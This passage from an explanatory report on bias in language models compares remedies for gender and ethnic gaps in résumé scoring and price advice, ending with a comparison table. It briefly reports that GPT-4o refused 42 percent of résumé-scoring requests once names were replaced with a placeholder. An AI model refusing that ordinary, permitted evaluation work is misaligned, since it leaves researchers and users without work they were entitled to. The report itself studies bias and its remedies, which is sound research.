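Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter from OpenAI to replace every name in their résumés with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests containing the placeholder, so they excluded that model from the analysis. For the other four models, the advantage for women was 0.139 points with names, and removing the names reduced it by 0.135 points.

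This result shows that the name caused the gap, but not how well the filter would work for real applicants. The male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining difference had to be chance. Real men and women also differ in what they write about themselves.

The identical prompts accidentally tested how much scores vary when the name stays the same. About 17 percent of the pairs received different scores, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7 percent of identical reruns. Anyone checking whether a remedy has left a gap has to allow for this variation.

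Other details in a résumé can reveal ethnicity and gender even when the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The résumés listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and the models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while much of the information about gender came from activities and hobbies.

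In the models' hiring choices, résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men generally did best, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian women did worst. When models compared each résumé with a version without these details, win rates for the best- and worst-performing groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their choices didn't reduce the difference, which averaged 7.2 points when they gave reasons.

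Some of this may reflect the activities themselves, since an employer could reasonably value robotics club membership. But in a separate check on four models, the researchers varied only the candidate's languages, which no job required. The version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often.

A model may also infer a person's background without changing its decision. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open models 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés had no names and all listed English as the only language, but some described interests or community work associated with an ethnic group. The models identified the intended group about 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but success rates ranged from 9 to 69 percent when the clues were faint. Yet suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed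 by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

The way researchers test for leftover bias can also create a gap. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, the models appeared to select minority candidates at only 39 percent of the rate for Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal, and the disadvantage disappeared. A company that checked its name filter with forced choices might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

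Rewriting a résumé may not remove these clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender was still easy to infer after researchers removed identifying details and made the wording gender-neutral. The remaining clues were a small set of word choices that weren't openly gendered. Ethnicity was much harder to infer. People who have a chatbot write their résumé could therefore reveal their gender through words they didn't choose.

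A two-line request about a bicycle contains far fewer clues to a person's identity than a résumé, so removing the seller's name should be more effective there. Hiding the user's identity is harder because a chatbot may have access to earlier conversations. Hiding it also might not raise anyone's pay. In Geiger and colleagues' test of salary advice, people who gave no pronouns received lower average figures than both men and women who gave theirs.

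Removing names also limits personalization. Salinas and colleagues point out that a customer-service chatbot may give people a better experience if it knows their names. For prices, a company can often avoid this trade-off by having the model calculate an offer without the name, then adding the name to the message. The trade-off is harder to avoid in negotiation advice. A chatbot that doesn't know the user is a woman can't warn her that an employer may react badly to hard bargaining, although it could ask whether she wants advice about that risk.

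The table below compares the remedies. It omits the "desperate" buyer persona, which is meant to offset a gap rather than remove its cause. Only the rows for Salinas and colleagues cover prices or salaries, and those rows show gaps by race unless noted otherwise.

| Remedy | Study | Models | Outcome tested | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a description | Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prices and salaries | $4 for bicycles, $24 for cars, $26,818 for houses, $30 to $2,110 for salaries |
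| Adding a listed value | Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prices | Under $1 for bicycles, $146 for cars, $263 for houses |
| Adding a prior salary | Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 | Salaries | $20 to $340 by race, $76 to $605 by gender |
| Telling the model to ignore identity, in short prompts | Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Yes-or-no decisions only, including hiring | Score of about 0.15, or 54% instead of 50% |
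| Giving instructions against bias, in detailed prompts | Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | Yes-or-no hiring decisions only | Up to 12 percentage points |
| Editing internal activity | Karvonen and Marks | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small | Yes-or-no hiring decisions only | Usually under 1 percentage point, always under 2.5 |
| Telling the model to ignore name and gender | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Candidate scores from 1 to 10 | 0.137 points, compared with 0.162 before |
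| Removing the name | Hoffstedde and colleagues | The same models without GPT-4o | Candidate scores from 1 to 10 | About 0.004 points, between identical prompts |
| Asking for reasons, with names already removed | Tan and colleagues | 18 models | Choices between two résumés | 7.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 before |
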